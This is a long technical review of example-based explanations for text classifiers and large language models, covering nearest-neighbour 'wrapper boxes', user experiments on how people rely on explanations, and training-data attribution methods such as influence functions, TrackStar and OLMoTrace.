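### Performance, faithfulness and simplicity

A prediction that depends on training examples can still be hard to explain if it depends on too many. Su and colleagues distinguish *n*, the number of examples the classifier uses, from *m*, the number a user sees. They measure faithfulness by completeness, so an explanation is fully faithful when *m* equals *n*.

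| What the developer does | Performance | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consults many examples and shows them all | High | High | Low |
| Consults many and shows a few | High | Low | High |
| Consults a few and shows them all | Possibly lower | High | High |

How hard the choice is depends on the classifier. The ToxiGen decision tree applies at most three tests to each statement, so it has at most eight leaves, and the average leaf holds at least 872 training statements. In the cluster version, every prediction of "benign" rests on the same 5,180 statements, so showing them all would give every such prediction the same explanation, which would be faithful but useless. Only the nearest-neighbour version uses few enough texts for a user to read them all.

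Showing only some of the training texts that voted can mislead users. One ToxiGen statement, labelled "harmful", argues that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The nearest-neighbour classifier labelled it "benign" after a vote among five training texts. The closest of these makes almost the same argument about society's obligations and is labelled "harmful", so at least three of the other four must have been labelled "benign". A user who saw only the closest text would see a reason for the opposite label from the one the classifier chose.

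Su and colleagues suggest choosing the closest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. If the user sees one example, this rule would replace the harmful text with a benign one, which would make the explanation look consistent but hide the best evidence that the prediction was wrong. Showing all five seems better for short statements like these, because the user can also see how close the vote was, such as 3–2 or 4–1.

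A developer could also use only the nearest neighbour's label, which would have been correct in this case. Su and colleagues report that early experiments with one, three, five, seven and nine neighbours gave fairly similar results, though they give no figures. If that is right, a classifier might lose little accuracy on these tasks by predicting from a single text, which would then be a completely faithful explanation of the prediction.

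### Which training examples would have to go

Su and colleagues also tested whether wrapper boxes could help someone contest a decision. Jinghan Yang, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had posed the problem in 2023 as finding a set of training examples whose removal would change the predicted label for a given input. Their two methods work for logistic regression. The faster one uses influence functions to estimate how much removing a set of examples would change the predicted probability. The slower one starts with the whole training set and repeatedly shrinks it, estimating how the parameters would change. Both return a set only if the estimated prediction crosses a threshold.

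Su and colleagues' method for wrapper boxes considers only training texts with the predicted label. It ranks them by closeness to the input or to the cluster's centre, then removes them in batches, refitting the simple classifier each time, until the prediction changes. It then searches the removed texts for a smaller set that also changes the prediction. Nearest neighbours need no refitting, so the method removes the closest text with the predicted label, adds the next neighbour to the top five, and recounts the labels.

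Suppose the eight nearest neighbours of an input, in order, have the labels benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, benign, benign, harmful. The first five vote 3–2 for "benign". Reversing the vote requires removing three of the benign texts ahead of the third harmful text, so that it moves from eighth place into the top five. With two labels and five equal votes, the smallest number of texts that must be removed is always the position of the third text with the losing label, minus five.

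| Classifier and method | ToxiGen: predictions flipped (%) | ToxiGen: median set | e-SNLI: predictions flipped (%) | e-SNLI: median set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fast | 27.13 | 51 | 0.39 | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slow | 26.49 | 33 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 12.02 | 24 | 3.23 | 89 |
| Clusters | 100 | 6,377 | 100 | 140,523 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 211 | 100 | 77.5 |

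Nearest neighbours succeeded for every input, with median sets of 211 texts on ToxiGen (3% of the training data) and 77.5 pairs on e-SNLI (0.014%). The perfect success rate is unsurprising, because deleting enough texts with the predicted label must eventually change the vote, and checking the result takes only a count. The set sizes are more informative. By the rule above, the third text with the other label was typically around 216th on the list of neighbours for ToxiGen, so for most inputs, nearly all of the closest texts had the predicted label.

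The comparison with logistic regression reflects the classifiers more than the search methods, since each method had to flip the predictions of a different classifier. Su and colleagues reproduced the earlier results on five other data sets, where the two methods flipped between 7% and 90% of predictions, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the low scores here. They suspect that the imbalance between labels hurt the methods on ToxiGen, and they point out that the threshold was designed for two labels, while e-SNLI has three. The medians are not directly comparable because they include only successful attempts. For example, the slow method's median of 2 on e-SNLI comes from about 11 of 9,824 inputs.

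The ToxiGen median of 6,377 for clusters cannot be right if the algorithm worked as described. The training set contains only 5,283 benign and 1,697 toxic statements, and the algorithm removes statements with one label from one cluster, so it could remove at most 5,154. Su and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Their broader conclusion, that clusters require very large sets, doesn't depend on this figure. In the mostly benign cluster, the algorithm would have to remove 5,129 benign statements before toxic ones became the majority, if the cluster otherwise stayed the same. The e-SNLI median of 140,523 is possible given the sizes of the e-SNLI clusters.

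It's unclear how a person would use a set of 211 statements to contest a decision. Removing them would change the label, but that doesn't mean anything is wrong with them, and many may be correctly labelled. A more natural complaint is that particular training texts are mislabelled. Su and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Yang and others that changes training labels instead of removing examples. When five neighbours vote between two labels, reversing the result never requires changing more than three of their labels, and a person could realistically check five texts for errors.

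### What the vote leaves unexplained

The flipping experiments keep the language model fixed. DeBERTa learned its representations from all the training texts, including the 211 that the method later removes from the vote. Su and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning it again without those texts would shift every representation and might give the input different neighbours. Their result therefore shows what would happen if the texts were left out of the vote, but a person contesting a decision might wrongly take it to show what would have happened if the system had never been trained on them.

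Similarity to the input determines a training text's influence only in the last step, the vote. A training text far from the input is not counted in the vote, but it may have helped shape the representations that determine which texts are. Influence functions could in principle estimate this effect for the original network, though with all the errors such estimates involve.

The neighbours' votes are easy to count, but it may be hard to see why those neighbours were chosen. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) points out that in high-dimensional settings, the neighbours themselves may be too complex for people to interpret. For an e-SNLI pair about two women embracing while holding takeaway packages, the nearest training pair was about two boys showing off their blue tongues. In both pairs, the hypothesis repeats part of the premise and leaves out a detail, so the match makes sense as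 an analogy. A user who expected another pair about women or packages might not notice the analogy. Su and colleagues hope that better language models will judge similarity more as people do, but they didn't test this.

The explanation also applies only to the wrapper box, as Su and colleagues state. If a company keeps the original network in service and shows the wrapper's neighbours, the neighbours are again a justification found after the prediction. The two systems can have similar accuracy and still give different labels. On ToxiGen, the original DeBERTa classifier was wrong on 17.2% of statements and the nearest-neighbour version on 16.3%, so they could disagree on as many as 33.5%. For image classifiers, *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) measures the share of test inputs on which the nearest neighbour and the network give the same label. Su and colleagues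 compare accuracy instead, so it is unknown how often their two systems agree.

A company that deploys the wrapper box itself avoids this objection. Its users would see the training texts whose labels decided the prediction. On these two tasks, overall accuracy would fall only slightly, but the system would miss more toxic statements. Su and colleagues ran no user study, so it is unclear whether users would understand the system any better.

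## Experiments on how people use the two kinds of explanation, 2003 to 2026

Su and colleagues did not test their wrapper boxes on users, but they state that earlier work has "consistently validated" example-based explanations. The experimental results are less consistent, and some of the work they cite, such as Han and colleagues' paper on influence functions, involved no users.

The experiments also measure different outcomes. Some test whether people like an explanation or find it convincing. Others test whether it helps people predict what the model will do with a new input, make the right decision about a case, or rely on the model only when it is right. An explanation can do well on one outcome and badly on another, and none of these outcomes shows whether a training example influenced the model.

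### Convincing cases, 2003 to 2006

In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey published what was probably the first experiment to test past cases as explanations with people, according to Gates and Leake in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. The experiment used a case-based program that predicted blood alcohol levels from facts about drinkers rather than from text. It compared how convincing 37 people found the predictions with no explanation, with the past case behind the prediction, and with a rule. They found the predictions significantly more convincing with cases than with rules.

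The cases were also faithful, since the program had based its predictions on them. But the experiment measured only whether people were convinced, which is a bad outcome when the prediction is wrong.

In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, the same group (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) added an estimate of the program's confidence and a text about the differences between the two cases. When confidence was low, users also saw a case that pointed the other way. In a preliminary test with 12 people, these warnings appeared to lower users' confidence in the system. Users need such warnings to know when to overrule a prediction, so a developer who judged explanations by users' confidence might remove the most useful part.

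In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham tested a program that advised doctors on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. They found its explanations made it more useful to practitioners. Gates and Leake report that 106 experts took part in one study of the system and 14 in another. The doctors saw a precedent case, a text justifying it, and a confidence estimate together, so the result does not show how much the case contributed.

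*Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports that nearest-neighbour explanations made a network's mistakes seem less incorrect to users. Neighbours like the 6s labelled "0" in Keane and Kenny's example could help a developer understand a mistake, but they could also lead a user to accept it.

### Deceptive hotel reviews

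In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) used a text task to measure people's decisions instead of their opinions. Participants had to distinguish genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from deceptive ones written by paid crowdworkers. People are very bad at this task, but a linear classifier that used word counts correctly classified 87% of the 320 test reviews.

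Each condition had about 80 crowdworkers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Some saw only the review. Others also saw the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, highlighted either in a single colour or in shades that showed each word's weight. Another group saw the two most similar training reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. Other groups saw the classifier's predicted label, with or without an explanation or a statement of its accuracy.

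| What participants saw with the review | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 |
| Predicted label and similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Predicted label and shaded words | 72.5 |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6 |
| (The classifier alone) | 87 |

Without the predicted label, explanations helped only slightly. The improvement was statistically significant for both kinds of highlighting but not for similar reviews, although the difference between shaded words and similar reviews was not significant either (*p* = 0.069). Lai and Tan suggest that reading two extra reviews and judging how similar they are takes effort. The highlights also had a drawback, because they did not show whether a word counted toward "genuine" or "deceptive", but participants may have worked this out from three practice reviews. One participant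 said that the deceptive practice reviews used "my" and "I" the most, and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

Adding an explanation to the predicted label raised participants' accuracy by 8 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that explanations improve decisions, because the classifier was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. Accepting every label would have given 87%, more than any group achieved.

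Their figures for the shaded words make it possible to estimate how selectively people followed the classifier. Let *a* be the share of its correct labels that people followed, and *b* the share of its wrong labels. Then

share of labels followed = 0.87*a* + 0.13*b* = 0.787

share of correct decisions = 0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *b*) = 0.725

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 0.79 and *b* ≈ 0.74, so people followed the classifier almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Their decisions improved mainly because they followed it more, and the explanation did little to help them find its mistakes.

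Meaningless explanations also increased trust. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words, people followed the classifier's label 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than when they saw the label alone. Real highlights raised this to 78.7%, so the choice of words mattered, but part of the effect came from having any highlights at all. People also followed the classifier more when told it was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, than when given no accuracy figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of that increase.

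### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, rather than make good decisions. Predicting a model's behaviour is closer to understanding it, since someone can make good decisions by accepting the labels of a model they don't understand.

The experiments used film reviews and tabular data about people's incomes. In one test, participants studied a model's predictions with or without explanations, then predicted its output on new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with the model's prediction, then predicted its output on an altered version. The new or altered inputs came without explanations, because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a user who sees "dreadful" highlighted as evidence for the predicted label can guess "negative" without understanding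 the model.

Hase and Bansal found that explanations clearly helped people in very few cases. LIME's feature scores helped people predict the model's outputs on tabular data but had no clear benefit on text. A prototype method helped on the altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a reason for caution about the early studies of convincingness.

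Word scores should work well in such a test of the three-word classifier. Someone who has learned that "not" counts −1 and "good" +2 can predict the classifier's output for any combination of the three words. Seeing that "good" and "not dull" are labelled positive would not be enough, because the classifier predicts negative for "not dull". Training examples would help with this task only if they showed the classifier's predictions as well as the labels.

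### Short biographies and complementary performance

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed participants both kinds of explanation for every case. They wanted to know whether people working with an AI system could be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Many earlier experiments had failed to find it.

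Thirteen participants read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Another thirteen judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was LIME's feature scores, and for the other eight it was the two nearest training examples. In the biographies, LIME's scores appeared as coloured words.

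| | Biographies: correct (%) | Incomes: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| AI alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Participants with AI and feature scores | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| Participants with AI and training examples | 71.2 | 71.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that examples produced complementary performance and feature scores did not. They call their statistical analysis exploratory, and this caution is justified because 71.2% and 64.4% on the biographies correspond to only 74 and 67 correct decisions out of 104. With examples, the improvement over participants alone was significant on biographies (*p* = 0.04) and marginally significant on incomes (*p* = 0.07). The researchers did not directly test examples against feature scores. Under a strict reading of the definition, highlights also reached complementary performance on the biographies, but the margin could easily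 be due to chance.

The difference between the two explanations is larger when the decisions are separated by whether the AI was right. These counts for the biographies come from the detailed breakdown that Chen and colleagues provide:

| Explanation | AI's prediction | Correct alone | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Right | 47 of 65 | 58 of 65 |
| Highlighted words | Wrong | 17 of 39 | 9 of 39 |
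| Training examples | Right | 41 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Training examples | Wrong | 20 of 39 | 19 of 39 |

People benefited when the AI was right, whichever explanation they saw. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with highlighted words and hardly at all with training examples. Because no condition showed the prediction without an explanation, the loss may have come from the wrong prediction itself rather than from the highlights, and the examples may have protected people against its effect.

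Participants had to think aloud, and their comments suggest why the explanations differed. The highlights were on the biography itself and distracted people from reading it. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". Some participants who had been right on their own changed their answer to match a wrong prediction, even though they thought the highlighted words were meaningless. With examples, participants could read the biography first and then compare it with the examples. One correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues as two examples about professors.

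The AI's errors on the examples were an especially useful signal. In ten decisions about biographies, the AI had mislabelled both neighbouring examples, and it was wrong about the biography itself in all ten. Participants were right in nine of these, though they had already been right in eight when they judged alone. In the other 29 decisions where the AI was wrong, they were right 10 times with examples and 12 times alone. Much of the benefit may have come from learning that the AI fails on texts like the one being judged, which a short warning could also convey.

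This signal would be much weaker for many neural networks. Chen and colleagues took the neighbours from the training set, and a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly will rarely be wrong on those texts. A developer could instead search texts held out from training. These would show more of the model's mistakes, but they would not be training examples, so they could not have influenced the model.

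The claim of complementary performance also depends on how often the AI was wrong. To study mistakes, Chen and colleagues made sure the AI was wrong on 6 of every 16 cases. On ordinary data, it was right for 75.4% of biographies and 80.8% of incomes. If participants kept the success rates they had with examples, they would be right on about 76% of ordinary biographies and 81% of incomes, about the same as the AI alone. The experiment is good evidence that examples can help people resist the AI's mistakes, but weak evidence that people and the AI together would do better than the AI alone in normal use.

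Chen and colleagues also suggest that examples may especially help people who know little about the task. The scores of the five participants who did worst alone rose from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people picked for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, so the suggestion needs a separate test.

Of the 26 participants, 11 preferred feature scores, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature scores had made better decisions with examples. They tended to like feature scores because these were quicker to take in.

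### Misreading coloured words

Highlights can mislead people even before they are used to make a decision. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with coloured words and asked how important a given word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any tendency to rate certain words higher had to come from the reader or the display. A second study used German sentences with a fact-checking task (25 people), and a third used integrated gradients instead of random colours (60 people).

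The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did mostly read the highlights as intended. But other factors shifted their answers:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to about eight letters in English. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may be why. This was the only distortion that appeared in all three studies.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings in the two studies with random colours.
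- In the English study with random colours, people gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, regardless of colour. They were apparently mixing what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them.

One participant rated a strongly coloured full stop only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason for it to matter. If a model relies on punctuation, readers may discount the highlights that show it, which is a serious problem for finding artifacts.

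Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, and that adjusting the colours reduced the upward drift in ratings during the experiment. They did not test whether these changes helped people make better decisions.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied highlights that explain answers to questions about a passage of text. First, 40 people produced 156 explanations by marking words or writing sentences. In the main experiment, 136 participants saw answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with these human explanations, highlights from integrated gradients or another gradient-based method, explanations by ChatGPT, or no explanation.

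Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they did the task. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations did worse. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest average score.

This reverses Lai and Tan's result, where more trust accompanied better decisions. The AI's accuracy probably explains the difference, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. Following an AI that is right 87% of the time helps people who would otherwise be guessing, but distrust is more useful when the AI is right only half the time. An explanation that only makes people more trusting will therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, so researchers need to report separately how well people decide when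 the AI is right and when it is wrong.

Pafla and colleagues note that explaining generated text may require looking at the influence of training data, but their experiment included no training examples. None of the other experiments described here showed people the training texts behind a language model's answer either. The evidence on examples comes from classifiers, where each example has a label that the user can compare with the prediction.

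### Experiments in which examples did worse

Three experiments, none of which involved text models, found less support for examples. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) studied how just people found automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, and Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied how fair people found predictions that a defendant would reoffend. In both, case-based explanations compared poorly with other kinds. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin (2021) measured decisions and reliance, and found no advantage for examples over feature scores.

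The first two results don't show whether examples help people make good decisions. A person refused a loan may reasonably object that another customer's failure to repay is no reason to refuse them. An example may even reveal that a decision was unfair, and a low fairness rating is then a sign that the explanation worked.

Wang and Yin's result is a more direct challenge. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the choice of examples. Wang and Yin always showed one example from the predicted class and one from another. They used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants could never learn that the model failed on similar cases. The examples also may not have been very similar to the input. This explanation fits the results with the biographies, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

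Su and colleagues have another reply, which is that none of the case-based systems in these three experiments gave faithful explanations. But participants could hardly have seen this, because texts used in the vote on a label look the same on screen as texts that a separate search found afterwards. Any difference in how fair people find the explanation would have to come from what the researchers tell them about it.

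The reply also undermines evidence in favour of examples. Su and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues among the studies that found benefits, but the random forest in that experiment did not use the neighbours to make its predictions. The objection that the examples were unfaithful therefore applies to this favourable result as well as to the unfavourable ones.

When a nearest-neighbour classifier shows every text that voted, the majority label always matches the prediction. Over many predictions, users might notice that texts found by a separate search sometimes have labels that contradict it. They might take such a contradiction as a fault in the explanation, but it can also be a sign that the prediction is wrong. Participants in the biography experiment used examples in this way, overruling the AI when the biography resembled examples with a different true label.

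A faithful display could therefore make some errors harder to detect, because the texts that caused the wrong label will also seem to support it. The user would still see whether the vote was close, but would lose a partly independent check on the label. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving two groups the same texts and predictions, telling one group that the texts decided the label and the other that a search found them afterwards. A second experiment could compare a real wrapper box with the original network to see which makes it easier for people to spot mistakes.

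### When people and models disagree about similarity

An example can help users only if they can see what it has in common with the input. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) warn in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that showing only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings as an explanation, and that the neighbour's relevance may not be clear to the user.

In the biography experiment, the search compared word counts, while participants compared biographies by the kind of journal or organisation they mentioned, by combinations of words such as "adjunct" and "lecturer", or by writing style. If a search ignores these features, some of the examples it returns will look irrelevant. The user then has to guess whether the model uses a similarity that people miss or the search returned a poor match.

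Several participants asked for the system to highlight similarities or differences between the input and the examples. The nine developers in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test had found far more artifacts when influential reviews came with highlighted words. Highlighting makes similarities easier to find, but it cannot make them seem relevant to someone who thinks the highlighted words do not matter.

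Han Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to change the representation itself in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. They asked people which of two items was more like a third, and used the answers as additional training data for a classifier. A standard loss for such judgments is

max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*⁺) − *d*(*x*, *x*⁻) + *m*)

where *d* is the distance between two representations, *x*⁺ is the item that people find closer to *x*, *x*⁻ is the other item, and *m* is a margin. The loss is zero once *x*⁺ is closer to *x* than *x*⁻ by at least that margin.

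Suppose people judge "not dull" to be more like "not good" than "good" is, because both phrases use negation. If the three-word classifier represents each text by its word scores, the squared distance from "not good" is 8 for "not dull" and 1 for "good". With a margin of 1, the loss is 8 − 1 + 1 = 8, so training would push the representations toward the human judgment.

Training a network to match human judgments of similarity can conflict with training it to classify, which works best when texts with different labels are far apart. People judge "not good" and "not dull" to be similar, but their correct labels are opposite, so the classification loss pushes them apart. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their networks on both objectives at once. In their experiments, people found the resulting neighbours more similar and made more accurate decisions with them than with neighbours from a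 network trained only to classify.

Those experiments used chest X-rays and pictures of butterflies and moths. Similarity between texts may be harder to learn, because people can compare two reviews by topic, tone, argument or wording, and the choice may depend on the task. A user checking whether a review is sarcastic needs different neighbours from one checking whether it is about the food.

As with wrapper boxes, users learn little about the old classifier from these neighbours if the developer keeps that classifier in service and uses the new representation only to choose which neighbours to display. This is true even if the neighbours help users make better decisions.

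## Explaining large language models by prompt words and by training data, 2022 to 2026

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, generates text instead of choosing a label. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train it to predict tokens in a vast collection of documents. They then usually fine-tune it on smaller datasets, such as instructions paired with good answers.

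Example-based explanation is harder for large language models. A training document has no label to compare with the output, and that comparison helped people most in the biography experiment. The output may be hundreds of tokens long, and different parts may depend on different documents. The English part of C4, a public collection of web text, has 365 million passages, and many newer training sets are much larger. Companies often don't disclose what they trained on, in which case outsiders can't retrieve training examples.

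The mathematics carries over more easily. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method, treats the prediction of missing tokens as a series of classifications in which the possible labels are the whole vocabulary. For a model that generates text from left to right, the loss on a response *r* is the sum of the losses on its tokens:

*L*(*r*) = −Σₜ log P(*r*ₜ | prompt, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

The gradient of this sum can go into the same influence formula as the gradient for a classifier.

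### Scoring the words of a prompt

The older methods of scoring words also work on prompts, except that the score now has to cover a whole response. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure how much less probable the response would be if one prompt token were unknown. They don't delete the token, which could leave a broken sentence. They average over every token *w* that could stand in its place, weighted by how likely the model finds it there:

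score of token *i* = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ_w P(*w* | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with *w* in place *i*) ]

Suppose a prompt contains "the film was not good" and the model answers "negative". For simplicity, assume the fourth word could only be "not", "very" or "quite", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that the model answers "negative" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 for these words. The weighted average is 0.33, so "not" scores log(0.8/0.33) = 0.89. If the model had answered "positive", "not" would score −1.21, because that answer is more likely with either of the other words.

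Shilpika and colleagues tried this on seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt began with the word "Passage", gave a few facts about the Cassini space probe, and asked when it was launched. A small Llama model gave a garbled reply, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. The model assigned a higher probability to an ending that would fit "Sentence". When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model answered 1997. They also replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives, and responses varied least when the replaced tokens had scores near zero. Rerunning the model on changed prompts gives good evidence that the scores are faithful, though seven prompts are very few.

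They also infer that the "Passage" format was unusual in the model's training data. Scores for prompt words can suggest this, but confirming it would require Llama's training data, which Meta has not published.

### Fact tracing and plain word matching

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, proposed fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model to state a given fact. To know the right answers in advance, they found facts that the language model mT5 got wrong, fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that state them, and kept the facts it then got right. For each of these facts, a good method should rank the sentences that state it above distractors.

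They compared TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training checkpoints, with similarity between the model's representations. Their baseline was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that doesn't use the model and scores texts by shared words, giving rare words more weight. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, here multiplied by 100.

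| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Any example with the same answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Similarity of representations | 64.3 | 99.6 |

BM25 did best on real facts, even though Akyürek and colleagues had tuned only the other methods. For the invented facts, they gave every entity four names, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity", so that a question and the sentence that answers it often shared few words. BM25 then did worse than TracIn, but similarity of representations did almost as well as TracIn. The result therefore shows that using the model helps, but not that measuring influence does.

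The results on real facts also raise doubts about what TracIn was measuring. It scored 62.4 with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model had learned these facts, and only 48.6 with checkpoints from the fine-tuning in which it learned them. Akyürek and colleagues point to saturation as the cause, because gradients are close to zero and carry little information once a model predicts a fact well. They may be right, but TracIn can't be tracking the learning closely if it works better with checkpoints from before the learning took place.

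The benchmark counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact. This is reasonable when the researchers added the sentences to the training data, but it assumes that a model learns a fact from sentences that state it.

### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used influence functions to estimate how a model's outputs would change if a given sequence were added to its training set. The models had up to 52 billion parameters. The obstacle was again the Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The study used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces that part with two tables of a million entries each that take far less work to invert. One table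 describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how its error signals vary together. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each of the main directions that the tables identify.

They found that the sequences that influenced larger models were related to the query more abstractly and less by shared wording. They also found that sequences in one language could influence a model's output in another. But the influence of a sequence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query.

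BM25 ignores word order, so it would give "Paris is the capital of France" and "the capital of France is Paris" the same score for any query. But a model that predicts from left to right learns different things from the two sentences, because only the second requires it to predict "Paris" from "the capital of France". Influence scores show this difference in how the model learns, which a list of similar texts would hide.

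This study covered few outputs. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that earlier work on models of this size scored only a small part of the training data for fewer than 100 predictions. Grosse and colleagues also narrowed the search partly by shared words, which could remove abstractly related passages before scoring.

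### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

Chang and colleagues scored every passage in C4 for 5,415 factual questions, using a model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained on C4. Their method, TrackStar, works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on each passage and divides every entry by its typical size during training.
2. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
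3. It adjusts the result with a matrix that stands in for the Hessian. The matrix also plays down whatever the questions have in common, such as their template.
4. It scales the result to length 1 and takes the dot product with the question's gradient, treated in the same way.

The result approximates Barshan and colleagues' relative influence. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for any number of questions.

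Chang and colleagues evaluated the ten highest-ranked passages for each question in two ways. They had another model judge whether any of the passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, which they call the tail-patch score.

| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Questions with such a passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
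|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (similarity from a separate text model) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that raise the answer's probability. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, and those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

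The gradient dot product failed because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) reports a similar problem in smaller language models fine-tuned as classifiers. In one model, the ten most influential training pairs for every NLI test pair came from the same 30 of the 10,000 training pairs. Fine-tuning a model on the influential examples worked no better than fine-tuning it on random ones.

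Chang and colleagues also examined the influential passages that did not state the fact. When the model correctly output Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about an American professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have produced an Ethiopian city because the first name is Ethiopian. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage listed a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as a podcast listing returned for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

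The passage about the professor would be a poor source for the claim, but it may be the better explanation, because it suggests that the model was guessing. A user who saw only the BM25 result, a passage that confirms the answer, might conclude that the model had learned it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses existing terms for this difference. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, and contributive attribution finds data that shaped it.

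The tail-patch score has its own bias toward gradient methods, because it measures the effect of one more training step on the finished model, which is close to what a gradient score estimates. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage may have no effect, because the model has nothing left to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with the most common facts. They also found that TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so part of the gap may close in better models.

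### Verbatim matches with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the trillions of tokens a model was trained on for stretches of text that also appear word for word in the model's output. This is possible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models.

The search uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps. The tool keeps maximal spans, which are matches that can't be extended, and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

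A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, which an ordinary web search cannot show. It does not measure how much a document influenced the output. If many documents contain the same sentence, the influence of any one of them may be close to zero. The model could also have produced a common phrase without having been trained on the matching document.

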